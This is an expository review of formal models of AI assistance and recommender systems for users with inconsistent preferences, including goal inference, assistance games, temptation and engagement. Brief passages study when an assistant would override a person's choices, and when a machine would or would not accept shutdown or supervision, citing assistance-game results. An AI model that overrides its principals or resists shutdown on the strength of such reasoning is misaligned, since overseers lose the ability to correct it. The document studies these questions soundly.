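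$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i)$$

Here $r(o)$ is the value of $o$ for its own sake, and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$, according to the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values flu at −10 and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. If she sees no value in the vaccination itself, it is worth 2 to her. A machine that saw her get vaccinated and had only an ordinary reward function might conclude that she enjoys injections. With this structure, it could infer that she wants to avoid flu, and predict that she would also want to avoid a colleague who has it.

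This would be useful to an assistant, because it could use a person's reasons for wanting something to predict when she would stop wanting it. The normative assumption is that people derive their values from more basic ones by instrumental reasoning, so they want whatever they believe will serve those basic values. Alice's evening orders may not fit this assumption. One action can also serve several basic values. Alice might be avoiding burgers to protect her heart or to stop her sister from commenting on her weight.

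de Font-Reaulx leaves open what to do when the beliefs are false. He imagines a person who values smoking only because he thinks it is nearly harmless. A machine with the right structure could work out both that he wants to smoke and that he would not want to if he knew the facts. It would still need to know which of the two to act on.

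## Models of an assistant that serves a person's goals

An assistant usually has to start helping before it knows exactly what a person wants. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues modeled this situation in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2006) and extended the model in a longer 2014 paper with the same title. The person in their model has one goal from a known list, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to open. The assistant can observe her actions and their results, but not her goal. This makes the problem a *partially observable* MDP, or POMDP, which is an MDP where part of the state is hidden.

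### Guessing the goal and choosing the help

The person and the assistant take turns. When she takes action $a$ in state $s$, the assistant updates its probability for each goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(g\mid O_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\,P(g\mid O_{t-1})\,\pi(a\mid s,g)$$

Here $O_t$ is everything the assistant has observed so far, $\pi(a\mid s,g)$ is the probability that a person with goal $g$ would take that action, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The assistant then gives each kind of help $a'$ a score, including the option of doing nothing, and picks the highest:

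$$H(s,a',O_t)=\sum_g Q_g(s,a')\,P(g\mid O_t)$$

$Q_g(s,a')$ is the expected total reward if the goal is $g$ and the assistant gives help $a'$ now and the best possible help afterwards.

The assistant needs a model of how people with each goal behave. Fern and colleagues start by assuming Boltzmann rationality, then adjust the model to the individual. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for finding a folder, which is tedious but not difficult.

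They tested the method on twelve computer science students, who moved around a grid of 49 squares, each with a door on every side. The computer gave each student a goal, such as fetching wood, and the assistant opened a door after each move. The students needed less than half as many actions as a perfect player would have alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25% of the actions, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In a cooking game, the saving was only about 40%. Many recipes shared ingredients, and the student had to put back anything the assistant fetched by mistake, so the assistant often did better to wait.

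Fern and colleagues assigned the goals because people in earlier informal trials had changed theirs halfway through. The model can't represent such a change, since the goal stays fixed until the person reaches it.

In a simpler version, the assistant only makes offers that the person is free to ignore, and Fern and colleagues prove a limit on how many she will reject. Each rejection at least halves the total prior probability of the goals that remain possible, so if her true goal had prior probability $p$, the assistant makes at most $\log_2(1/p)$ wrong offers. With eight equally likely folders, the limit is three. But the proof assumes that she accepts an offer only if it serves her goal and that a wrong offer does her no harm. If the assistant offers a burger to Alice while she is dieting, she may well accept it, and in Gul and Pesendorfer's model she is worse off even if she resists.

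### Three orders and a request

Suppose Alice's assistant starts with even odds on two endorsed goals, "healthy" and "indulgent", and she then orders fast food three times. If a person with the healthy goal orders it with probability 0.1 and a person with the indulgent goal with probability 0.9, the probability of "healthy" becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.1^3}{0.5\times 0.1^3+0.5\times 0.9^3}\approx 0.001$$

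A designer who allows for temptation might raise the 0.1 to 0.6. The assistant could also use Alice's earlier request to be refused fast food as evidence of her goal. Suppose a person with the healthy goal makes such a request with probability 0.5 and a person with the indulgent goal with probability 0.02.

| Evidence | Probability of "healthy", ignoring temptation | Probability of "healthy", allowing for temptation |
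|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three orders | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| Three orders and the request | 0.03 | 0.88 |

The request multiplies the odds on "healthy" by 25. Each order divides them by 9 if the designer ignores temptation, and by 1.5 if the designer allows for it. It therefore takes two orders to outweigh the request in the middle column and eight in the right-hand one. The designer can't tell which column to use from Alice's behaviour alone, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

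The calculation also assumes that Alice still has the goal she had when she made the request. If there is a 20% chance that she has since switched to the other goal, the request multiplies the odds by only about 3.5, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.51.

The assistant can now order the burger, refuse in a way that Alice can't get around, or leave the choice to her. Let a dinner that fits her goal be worth 1 and the other dinner −1. When the probability that Alice has the healthy goal is 0.88, refusing is worth 0.76. Leaving the choice to her is worth −0.08, because even with the healthy goal she orders the burger six times in ten. When the probability is 0.51, refusing is worth only 0.02 and leaving the choice to her is worth 0.29. The assistant therefore lets her choose when it is unsure of her goal, which seems right.

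Asking her would be better still, because an honest answer would raise the expected value to 1. But the score $H$ is calculated as if the goal will be clear after one step anyway, so it doesn't include the benefit of asking. Fern and colleagues didn't include questions in their experiments, though they expect a little planning ahead would be enough to handle them.

### The assistance game

The person in Fern and colleagues' model behaves as if she doesn't know that the assistant is trying to work out her goal. In an *assistance game*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016 as "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning", the person and the machine both choose their policies with the other in mind. Formally, the game is an MDP in which each player has a set of actions, and both players' actions affect the transitions and the reward $R$. It also has a set $\Theta$ of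 possible preferences, a discount factor $\gamma$, and a probability distribution over the starting state and the person's preferences $\theta$. Only the person knows $\theta$, but both players try to maximise the same quantity:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^t R(s_t,a^H_t,a^A_t;\theta)\right]$$

Here $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $a^A_t$ is the assistant's.

The person's actions now produce reward and also give the assistant evidence of what she wants. Suppose Alice values pizza tonight at 3 and salad at 2, and the assistant will stock her kitchen for the week based on what she orders. She values a kitchen full of frozen pizza at 1 and one full of vegetables at 4. Ordering salad brings her 6 in total and ordering pizza brings her 4, so she should order salad, even though she would enjoy pizza more tonight. However, a person tempted by the pizza is unlikely to make this choice.

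*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out three principles behind assistance games: the machine's only objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and the ultimate source of information about them is her behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier used these ideas to study shutdown, and found that whether a machine would let a person switch it off depends on how uncertain it is about her preferences and how rational she is.

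In the example of Alice's dinner, if her choices always fit her goal, leaving the choice to her is worth 1, and the assistant can't do better. If she makes a mistake one time in ten, leaving it to her is worth 0.8, still more than the 0.76 for refusing. But if temptation makes her choose wrongly six times in ten when her goal is healthy, refusing is far better. So an assistant that accurately models her weakness has a reason to override her, and that reason gets stronger as the assistant becomes surer of her goal.

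Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which the person sends the machine messages about which actions she prefers. The machine always remains under her supervision if she is rational, but if she is only boundedly rational, it can remain under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utility function.

### Options that a person cannot compare

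Benavoli and colleagues then drop the assumption that a person can rank every pair of options. Suppose Alice can't say whether an evening with her sister is better than an exercise class, because family and fitness matter to her in different ways. If the assistant makes her choose every time, she may pick her sister on Monday and the class on Thursday. They prove that a person in this position will look boundedly rational to the assistant, although she has made no mistake. The assistant could then conclude that it has less reason to let her decide.

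A person who can't compare two options isn't indifferent between them. If Alice were indifferent between time with her family and a fitness class, free parking at the gym would be enough to make her choose the class. If she can't compare the two, free parking probably won't settle the choice. An assistant could record this difference if she were able to answer "I can't compare these", but people who rate pairs of chatbot answers for training usually have to pick one.

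Benavoli and colleagues also propose ranking obedience to a shutdown instruction infinitely far above the benefits of finishing the task. A similar rule for Alice's latest instruction would stop the assistant from overriding her on Friday. But her original request was to ignore what she would say later, so the rule would also make that request useless. Someone would have to decide which of her instructions gets infinite weight.

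### Learning to help with little regret

Even if the person and the assistant want the same thing, they may not understand each other's signals at first. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study whether they can learn to work together over $T$ rounds. In each round the person sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees her action and responds, and then both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The measure of failure is *assistance regret*:

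$$\alpha\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)})-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_H^{(t)},a_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)})$$

The first sum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned, and the second is what the two players earned. The factor $\alpha$ sets how much of the best result they have to match.

Checking every pair of policies to find the best one is impractical even in small games. With ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player, there are $10^{20}$ pairs. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms for $\alpha=1-1/e$, or about 63%, and prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most computer scientists doubt. Regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after 10,000 rounds is 1,000,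 or 0.1 per round. If the players agree in advance on a code that links sequences of her actions to policies for the assistant, regret grows roughly as $T^{1/2}$, or 0.01 per round over the same 10,000 rounds.

The method works because the two players learn differently. The person repeatedly works out a good joint plan from her past preferences and follows her part, but she rarely changes the plan. The assistant learns from the rewards how to respond, and it adapts fast enough to catch up after each change.

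This requires a lot of the person, who has to follow a prescribed algorithm. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, but no one scores for Alice's assistant how well dinner served her. The sequence of preferences must be fixed before play begins, so nothing the assistant does can affect what she wants later. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that there are fundamental limits on learning without this condition, which often fails when a machine can influence what a person wants.

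The model allows the person's preferences to change every round but scores each round by the preference she has at the time. If Friday's craving counts as Friday's preference, the assistant gets the best possible score for ordering the burger. An assistant could therefore have very low regret and still not help Alice pursue the goal she endorses.

### Acting on what stands in the way

Sometimes a person has already stated her goal but has trouble reaching it. Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, model tasks like physiotherapy, which require sustained effort and offer little immediate reward. The patient plans with her own MDP, but she may discount the future so heavily, or find the exercises so unpleasant, that her best plan is to quit. The machine can temporarily raise her discount factor,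 for instance by having her vividly imagine a future event, or make a session less burdensome, for instance with a badge.

For a patient who is $k$ steps from the goal, the value of carrying on is

$$V(k)=r_g\,q^k+r_b\,\frac{1-q^k}{1-\gamma},\qquad q=\frac{\gamma p_g}{1-\gamma(1-p_g)}$$

where $r_g$ is the reward for recovery, $r_b$ is the (negative) burden of a session, $p_g$ is the chance that a session makes progress and $\gamma$ is her discount factor.

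Suppose recovery is worth 10 to a person, and each session is worth −1 but always makes progress. If she skips a session, she quits, and quitting gives her a reward of 1 one step later. Her usual discount factor is 0.5, and the machine can raise it to 0.8 for one session at a time.

| Sessions left | Carrying on at 0.5 (quitting is worth 0.5) | Carrying on at 0.8 (quitting is worth 0.8) | What the machine should do |
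|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 7.00 | Nothing, because she will carry on anyway |
| 2 | 1.00 | 4.60 | Nothing, because she will carry on anyway |
| 3 | −0.50 | 2.68 | Intervene |
| 4 | −1.25 | 1.14 | Intervene |
| 5 | −1.63 | −0.08 | Nothing, because it can't persuade her |

Nofshin and colleagues prove that in their basic model the machine's best policy always has this shape, although any of the three regions may be empty. If interventions are expensive, the machine should also wait until she is closer to recovery. The proof extends to some more complicated models of people, including those in which motivation grows as the goal gets nearer.

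The evidence that the method works comes only from simulations. The machine learned a simulated person's parameters within a few attempts at the task, while a standard learning method needed hundreds. The new method also beat the alternatives in nine of twelve tests in which the simulated people differed slightly from the model. It did poorly when it measured progress towards the goal wrongly, and every method did poorly when the burden of the task varied unpredictably. The model assumes that an intervention works equally well each time it is used, but Nofshin and colleagues note that people get used to reminders and rewards.

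It is also odd to call the patient's discount factor a defect, because she discounts at a constant rate and so doesn't have present bias. With five sessions left, quitting is the best choice by her own judgment, and she would have judged it the same way earlier. The model overrides that judgment because she has said that she wants to recover. This normative assumption is reasonable for someone who has signed up for physiotherapy. Nofshin and colleagues say that the method should be used only with people who already have a long-term goal, and that the machine must not change that goal.

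### Making the long-run choice attractive now

A helper can also leave a person's impatience alone and add rewards that make the right step attractive today. Falk Lieder and colleagues tested this approach in 2019. They replaced the reward $r$ for each step with

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most total reward that she can expect from state $s$ onwards. The bonus is therefore the amount by which a step improves her prospects.

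Suppose $\gamma=1$ and she faces the earlier task, which is worth $-6$ on the day and 8 later. Her prospects are worth 2 before the task, 8 once she has done it and 0 if she misses it. Doing the task now scores $-6+(8-2)=0$ and skipping it scores $0+(0-2)=-2$, so she will do it even if she cares only about today.

A theorem from machine learning guarantees that bonuses of this form never change which policy is best, because each depends only on the states before and after a step. Ordinary points schemes lack this guarantee. With $\gamma=1$, someone who leaves a state and later returns to it earns no bonus overall, so she can't collect points by creating pointless work.

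In the first experiment, 186 people planned flights between cities in a game where the best route began with a loss. The median player lost 18.75 points per round without bonuses and gained 5 with the calculated bonuses. Bonuses that rewarded moving towards the most profitable city didn't help significantly. In a second version, with 316 people, stars that combined the bonus with the ordinary reward helped, but stars that showed the bonus separately didn't, apparently because people had trouble adding the two numbers.

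The next experiment was closer to everyday procrastination. People received five writing assignments and a $20 bonus for finishing them all. Scientific American reports that 120 people took part, and that 85% of those who used the tool finished every assignment, compared with 56% of the others. Giving the same number of points for every assignment made no difference. Most of the benefit came from getting people started. Of those with the calculated bonuses, 87% finished the first assignment, compared with 60% of the others, and almost everyone who finished the first finished the rest.

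In the last experiment, people had two equally difficult projects, one worth $20 and the other $1. Only 11% of those with the calculated bonuses worked on the $1 project, compared with 33% of those without points and 42% of those whose points depended on the length of the task. More people finished the $20 project with the bonuses than without them (42% against 35%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. The bonuses didn't make people feel less autonomous.

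The results are encouraging, but the researchers had set the goals themselves, so they knew what each step was worth. To calculate Alice's bonuses, someone would have to assign a number to the value of her health and of dinner with her son. If the numbers were wrong, the bonuses would lead her just as efficiently towards the wrong goal.

### What a person becomes able to do

A helper could instead be judged by what it makes a person able to do. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, build a formal model on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which describes people's lives in terms of *functionings*, meaning things that they may have reason to do or be. A person $i$ has a set $\mathcal{X}_i$ of resources available to her, personal characteristics $c_i$ and social conditions $s_i$. She can choose among a set $\mathcal{F}$ of ways to use her resources,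 and each way $f$ turns a bundle of resources $x$ into functionings. Her freedom is the set of all the combinations of functionings that she could reach:

$$Q_i=\{f(x;s_i,c_i):x\in\mathcal{X}_i,\ f\in\mathcal{F}\}$$

The same resource can be worth different amounts to different people. A two-storey house gives safer shelter to someone with strong legs than to someone who has trouble with stairs.

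When Alice is tired in the evening, she may be unable to make herself a hot meal that suits her health. An assistant that arranged a delivery of chopped vegetables would add that meal to her set, while one that secretly blocked the restaurant's app would remove the burger and add nothing. Either might end her fast-food orders, so a observer couldn't tell the two apart from a record of those orders, but only the first expands what she can do. Information counts as a resource in the model, so telling her about a test result might help her too.

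London and Heidari hold that meaningful help must enable a person to advance her own life plan and respect her basic rights, including a minimum level of functioning in separate areas of life. Giving her more options is not enough. They object to a single utility function because it implies that any part of a life can be traded for any other. They also object to models that define help as bringing about whatever goal a person sets, because the goal may be trivial or the means may be wrong. Their framework classifies some failures as unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception, exploitation or domination, even when the system and the person are pursuing the same goal.

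Temptation is awkward for this approach because when Alice asks the assistant to refuse her, she is asking for fewer options. The best reply is probably that keeping to a plan is itself a functioning, which the refusal makes available to her. But an assistant can use that reply only if it knows that the plan is hers, and the model doesn't specify how it could establish this. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and don't intend anyone to program its criteria into a computer.

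### When preferences are a poor record of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a model that starts with preferences leaves out what explains them. They think a machine can reasonably learn a reward function for a narrow task, where people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. The game with the doors is such a task, since the students only wanted to reach the wood in as few actions as possible, but Alice's dinner isn't, because it involves her health, her pleasure and her son.

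One criticism of reward functions is that they treat preferences as static and complete. The models by Fern, Nofshin and Lieder and their respective colleagues all hold the person's goal fixed while the assistant helps her. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let preferences change but don't give any of them authority over the others. Benavoli and colleagues handle incomplete preferences better, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly suggest replacing a single utility with a range or a list of values.

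They also criticise Boltzmann rationality, because people's mistakes follow patterns and aren't just random. Raising 0.1 to 0.6 in Alice's case corrects for one such pattern, but a designer working from a list of known biases may leave out an important one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models in which mistakes come from people's limited capacity to think. This approach seems promising for confusing choices, but less so for Alice, who might think about the burger for an hour and still order it.

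A goal in these models can be as complicated as anyone likes, but the designer has to think of it. For example, a designer could add "healthy, except when her son visits" to the list. Fern and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how a machine could learn the list of goals by observation.

Suppose Alice's son was visiting on all three nights, and the designer adds a third goal to account for this. A person with this goal has a 0.9 probability of ordering fast food on such nights and a 0.4 probability of asking to be refused in general. If the three goals start out equally likely, the probability of "healthy" falls from 0.88 to 0.26 and the new goal has a probability of 0.70, even though Alice has done nothing different. Her orders on nights when her son is away would help to show whether the new goal is right, but the assistant can use them only if someone has thought to include his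 visits in the model.

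## Models of recommender systems whose users give in to temptation

A recommender system has less information than Alice's assistant, because its users rarely tell it their goals. It chooses the next video mostly from records of what people clicked on and how long they stayed, and designers often treat a long stay as a sign that the user is happy. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this inference can be wrong even on a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy.

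They compare such a platform to the host of a party where a guest has absent-mindedly eaten most of a bowl of potato chips. A kind host might refill the bowl, but the guest might either want more chips or hope that somebody will move the bowl out of her reach. If she had finished a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume that she wanted more.

### One more item

The user in their model watches one item after another. Kleinberg and colleagues divide her into *system 1*, which reacts impulsively to the item she has just watched, and *system 2*, which looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. Four numbers describe her situation:

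| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $v$ | The average value to system 2 of an item that she still wants |
| $W$ | What she would gain elsewhere in the time that one item takes |
| $q$ | The chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more |
| $p$ | The chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave |

They call $q$ the *span* of the content and $p$ its *moreishness*.

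A visit has two phases. In the first, the user still wants more. She watches one item for certain, a second with probability $q$, a third with probability $q^2$ and so on, for an average of $1/(1-q)$ items. Each is worth $v-W$ to her, after subtracting what she gives up elsewhere. System 1 makes no difference in this phase, since she would stay anyway.

The second phase begins when she has had enough. She can leave only after an item that doesn't appeal to system 1, so she watches $p+p^2+\dots=p/(1-p)$ further items on average. She gets nothing from these and loses $W$ on each. If $S$ is her utility from a visit and $T$ is the number of items she watches, then

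$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

She foresees all this, and if her expected utility is negative, she doesn't visit.

Suppose $W=1$, $v=2$ and $q=0.8$, so that she wants five items on average:

| Moreishness $p$ | Items watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Just above 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

If a platform kept raising $p$, visits would get steadily longer until the user suddenly quit. Visits are longest at $p=5/6$, where she watches ten items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness changes, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with zero utility. They suggest that this may be why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the platform's heaviest users.

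### Why the length of a visit says so little

If the average visit lengthens from five items to nine, the platform may have raised $p$ from 0 to 0.8, which cuts the user's utility from 5 to 1. Or it may have kept $p$ at 0 and raised $q$ to 0.89, which increases her utility from 5 to 9.

More detailed records of visit lengths don't solve the problem. The length of a visit is the sum of two random waiting times, one governed by $q$ and the other by $p$, so swapping the values of $q$ and $p$ leaves the distribution of lengths unchanged. With $v=4$, a feed with $q=0.8$ and $p=0.5$ is worth 14 to the user and one with $q=0.5$ and $p=0.8$ is worth 2, but no number of timed visits could distinguish them. Visit length also doesn't depend on $v$. In the original example with $p=0$, raising $v$ from 2 to 3 would double the user's utility without changing the length of her visits.

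A browser plug-in that rearranged the feed purely for the user's benefit would have the same problem if it relied on the same records, so replacing a greedy company with a benevolent one isn't enough to solve it.

Engagement can also be misleading without temptation. Suppose someone wants to repair a tap. A good set of videos has $v=2$ and $q=0.8$, so she watches five and gains 5. A padded series has $v=1.4$ and $q=0.9$, so she watches ten and gains 4. She never loses control, but she needs longer to get what she came for. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse than the best content only if it is either more moreish or has both a longer span and a lower value.

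Engagement is a good guide when neither can happen much. If no content has $p$ above 0.1, all values lie within 0.05 of 2, and the best feed keeps the user for five items, their bound implies that maximising engagement reduces her utility by less than 0.73, out of about 5.

Removing everything moreish would also be wrong, because content that appeals to system 1 may be more enjoyable for system 2 as well. Suppose $v=2+0.8p$. Her utility then rises from 5 at $p=0$ to 6 at $p=0.5$, even though she watches one more item than she wanted. Her utility falls as $p$ increases further, and she quits once $p$ reaches just under 0.9.

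### Surveys, breaks and return visits

A platform could ask users how many items they had wanted to watch. At $p=0.8$, the user watches nine items but wanted to watch only five, and the platform can work out $p$ from this gap of four. Trying to eliminate the gap would be a mistake, because the user in the last example does best with one unwanted item, and a user who never visits has no unwanted items.

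A platform could also ask people after each visit how worthwhile it was, and check whether longer visits score better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that among very long visits the answer depends on which of $p$ and $q$ is larger. With $v=2$ and $W=1$, longer visits are better on average when $p$ is below $q$, worse when it is above, and neither when the two are equal. This test can mislead a platform, because at $p=0.5$ longer visits score better even though raising $p$ from 0 to 0.5 has already made the user worse off. To judge a change to the feed, the platform should compare surveys taken before and after it, which Kleinberg and colleagues also propose.

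Breaks can help show whether a feed is holding users against their wishes. In the model, a break is an item with low value and low moreishness that leaves the user's wants unsatisfied. If every tenth item is a break with $v=0$, $p=0$ and $q=1$, utility in the feed with $p=0.8$ rises from 1 to about 1.9, and visits shorten from 9 items to 8.1. In the feed with $p=0$, utility falls from 5 to 4.4, because the breaks only waste time. If many users leave immediately after a break, the feed was probably holding them against their wishes. If more users switch on breaks for themselves, that is evidence of the same thing, much as a wish for commitment is.

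When a page shows several thumbnails, any one of them may also tempt the user to stay. If each does so independently with probability 0.1, the user is tempted 27% of the time with three thumbnails and 65% of the time with ten. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails to maximise engagement therefore tends to show too many. Kleinberg and colleagues found an exception, in which more options made the user so wary of being drawn in that she watched less and gained more.

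Visits may be the most useful evidence, because system 2 decides whether to make them. Suppose the value of the user's other activities, $W$, varies evenly between 0 and 2 from day to day, and she visits only on days when the feed is worth it:

| Feed (with $v=2$) | Items per visit | Days on which she visits | Items per day overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0.8$, $p=0$ | 5 | 100% | 5 |
| $q=0.8$, $p=0.5$ | 6 | 83% | 5 |
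| $q=0.8$, $p=0.8$ | 9 | 56% | 5 |
| $q=0.89$, $p=0$ | 9 | 100% | 9 |

Visits to the last two feeds are equally long, but she stays away from the more moreish feed nearly half the time and returns to the better one every day. Her total consumption stays at five items a day as $p$ rises, so a platform that tracked only the total would conclude that nothing had changed.

*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this difference between staying and returning. It treats a user's probability of returning as a sign of utility, and uses temporal point processes, which model when events happen, to separate utility from engagement.

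Using return visits has an advantage over surveys, since every platform already records them. But people also return from habit or because a friend sent them a link, and in those cases system 2 may not have made the decision. A rare visit can also be valuable, as when someone opens a tax guide every April.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) models users who return more often when recommendations are good, but whose interest is depleted by frequent use. Its equations come from ecology, where they describe predators that go hungry after eating too many prey. The paper's algorithm suggests breaks so that interest can recover, and it clearly outperformed short-sighted alternatives on partly simulated data. However, its objective is to maximize the long-run number of interactions, so the breaks could work against a user who wants to spend less time on the platform.

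### Choosing what the user will choose

On a service such as Netflix, the user's main decision is what to watch, and a worthy recommendation doesn't help her if she ignores it. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) describes how one of its authors joined Netflix when it still mailed DVDs, ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, and returned it unwatched four months later. That author finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

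Their model gives each item an *enrichment*, the value a particular user gets from consuming it, and a *temptation*, its immediate appeal to her. Write these as $e$ and $t$. She picks the option with the highest *choice score*:

$$\lambda e+(1-\lambda)t$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much enrichment matters to her when she chooses. She can always choose something off the platform. Unlike in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, resisting a temptation does not lower her utility.

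Suppose $\lambda=0.4$ and she could otherwise gamble online, which has enrichment 2 and temptation 6. Gambling scores $0.4\times2+0.6\times6=4.4$. A lecture with enrichment 9 and temptation 1 scores only 4.2, so she ignores it and gambles, which gives her an enrichment of 2. A quiz show with enrichment 6 and temptation 5 scores 5.4, so she watches it and gets an enrichment of 6. Offering the quiz show therefore helps her more than offering the lecture, even though the lecture is more enriching.

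The ranking can change with what else she could do. On other evenings her alternative is studying for an exam, with enrichment 10 and temptation 2, which scores 5.2. The quiz show now does harm by keeping her from her books. Suppose each alternative comes up half the time:

| Item (enrichment, temptation) | Choice score | Enrichment if she could gamble (4.4) | Enrichment if she could study (5.2) | Average |
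|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture (9, 1) | 4.2 | 2 (she gambles) | 10 (she studies) | 6 |
| Science show (7, 3.5) | 4.9 | 7 | 10 (she studies) | 8.5 |
| Quiz show (6, 5) | 5.4 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Cat videos (1, 9) | 5.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The science show is best because it is tempting enough that she chooses it over gambling, but not so tempting that she chooses it over studying. If the platform also listed the cat videos, she would watch those every night, and her average would fall from 8.5 to 1.

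Anwar and colleagues prove that a *greedy* rule is optimal. In each round, the platform recommends the remaining item with the highest expected enrichment for that round alone, allowing for the chance that the user does something else. The platform has to know every enrichment, temptation and weight, and how often each alternative comes up, but not which alternative the user has in the current round. The rule is optimal even though an item disappears once the user has consumed it, which could otherwise make it better to save good items for later.

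Because the user always takes the option with the highest score, a list of recommendations has the same effect as its most appealing item. The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. Suppose the best plan opened with an item other than the greedy choice. The plan must be greedy from the second round on, because the theorem already holds for a shorter horizon. If the greedy plan would also have reached that opening item later, moving the item to its greedy place changes only the order. Otherwise, the platform can replace that item with one whose expected enrichment is at least as high. Either way, starting greedily does no worse. The argument depends on the alternatives being equally likely in every round and on the user's tastes staying the same.

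### Learning enrichment from ratings

A platform can't observe enrichment or temptation directly, so Anwar and colleagues estimate them by comparing users' choices with their ratings. They assume that a rating, like a choice, depends on a weighted mixture of enrichment and temptation, but that users give enrichment more weight when rating an item than when choosing one, because rating takes more reflection.

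Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.8 in ratings and 0.4 in choices. The quiz show then has a choice score of 5.4 and a rating score of 5.8:

$$0.4e+0.6t=5.4,\qquad 0.8e+0.2t=5.8$$

The only solution is $e=6$ and $t=5$. If the two weights were equal, the equations would contain the same information, and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation. The method also has to estimate the weights from many users and items at once.

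Trusting ratings more than clicks is a normative assumption, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour alone. It is plausible for cat videos, but less so when someone gives a documentary five stars because she wishes she enjoyed documentaries.

The platform also needs information about the user's alternatives to it. Anwar and colleagues assume that it can detect when a user has turned down all its recommendations, that the choice scores of her alternatives follow a normal distribution, and that a short survey can measure how enriching those alternatives are on average. They also assume that an alternative's enrichment and choice score are independent, which seems wrong for the student. When she turns down the science show, she always studies, which is worth 10, but the method would use 6, the average of studying and gambling. It would therefore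 value the science show at 6.5 instead of the correct 8.5. If the quiz show had an enrichment of 7, the method would recommend that instead and keep her from studying.

The first test of the method used 1,000 simulated users, 250 items and 100 outside options. After 25 rounds of random recommendations, each algorithm had 50 rounds to make the users' consumption as enriching as possible. The greedy method did best, both with full knowledge and with estimates. When the outside options were tempting but poor, recommending by clicks also beat recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those worse options.

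The second test used MovieLens, a website where people rate films. Its data contain 32 million ratings of 87,500 films by about 201,000 people, but don't show which films people had to choose from. To reconstruct the choices, Anwar and colleagues sampled users and films, treated 25 of each user's ratings as separate occasions when that user had watched something, and generated the recommendations that a ratings-based system might have made each time. Films outside the sample counted as outside options. They fitted their model to this record, simulated 50 more rounds, and repeated the whole process five times. The greedy method gave the average user more enrichment than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

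This is weak evidence that the method would help real viewers. The ratings came from people, but the researchers simulated the clicks and treated the fitted model as the truth, and they had already proved that the greedy method is best when the model is true. They also assumed that MovieLens ratings contain no temptation, because the site exists for rating films rather than watching them. If the weight on enrichment were really 0.8, this assumption would lead them to estimate the enrichment of the cat videos as 2.6 when it is actually 1.

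### Users who train their feed

Users who know that a system learns from them can adjust their behavior to influence what it learns. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how much foresight this takes. The model is a game in which users first commit to how often they will accept each kind of content. The algorithm then responds in the way that maximizes engagement. A user's system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and system 1 decides how long the user stays.

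In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Suppose she lets ten songs play once she accepts the singer, but only five once she accepts calm music. The calm session is worth 5 to her and the singer's is worth 4.

If she accepts every recommendation, the algorithm does better by playing the singer. If she accepted the singer less than half the time, each recommendation of the singer would bring fewer than five songs on average, and calm music would be the better choice for the algorithm too. But when she opens the app, the algorithm has no information about what she wants. If enough other people come for the singer, it will start everyone with the singer, and she will have to show that she wants something else.

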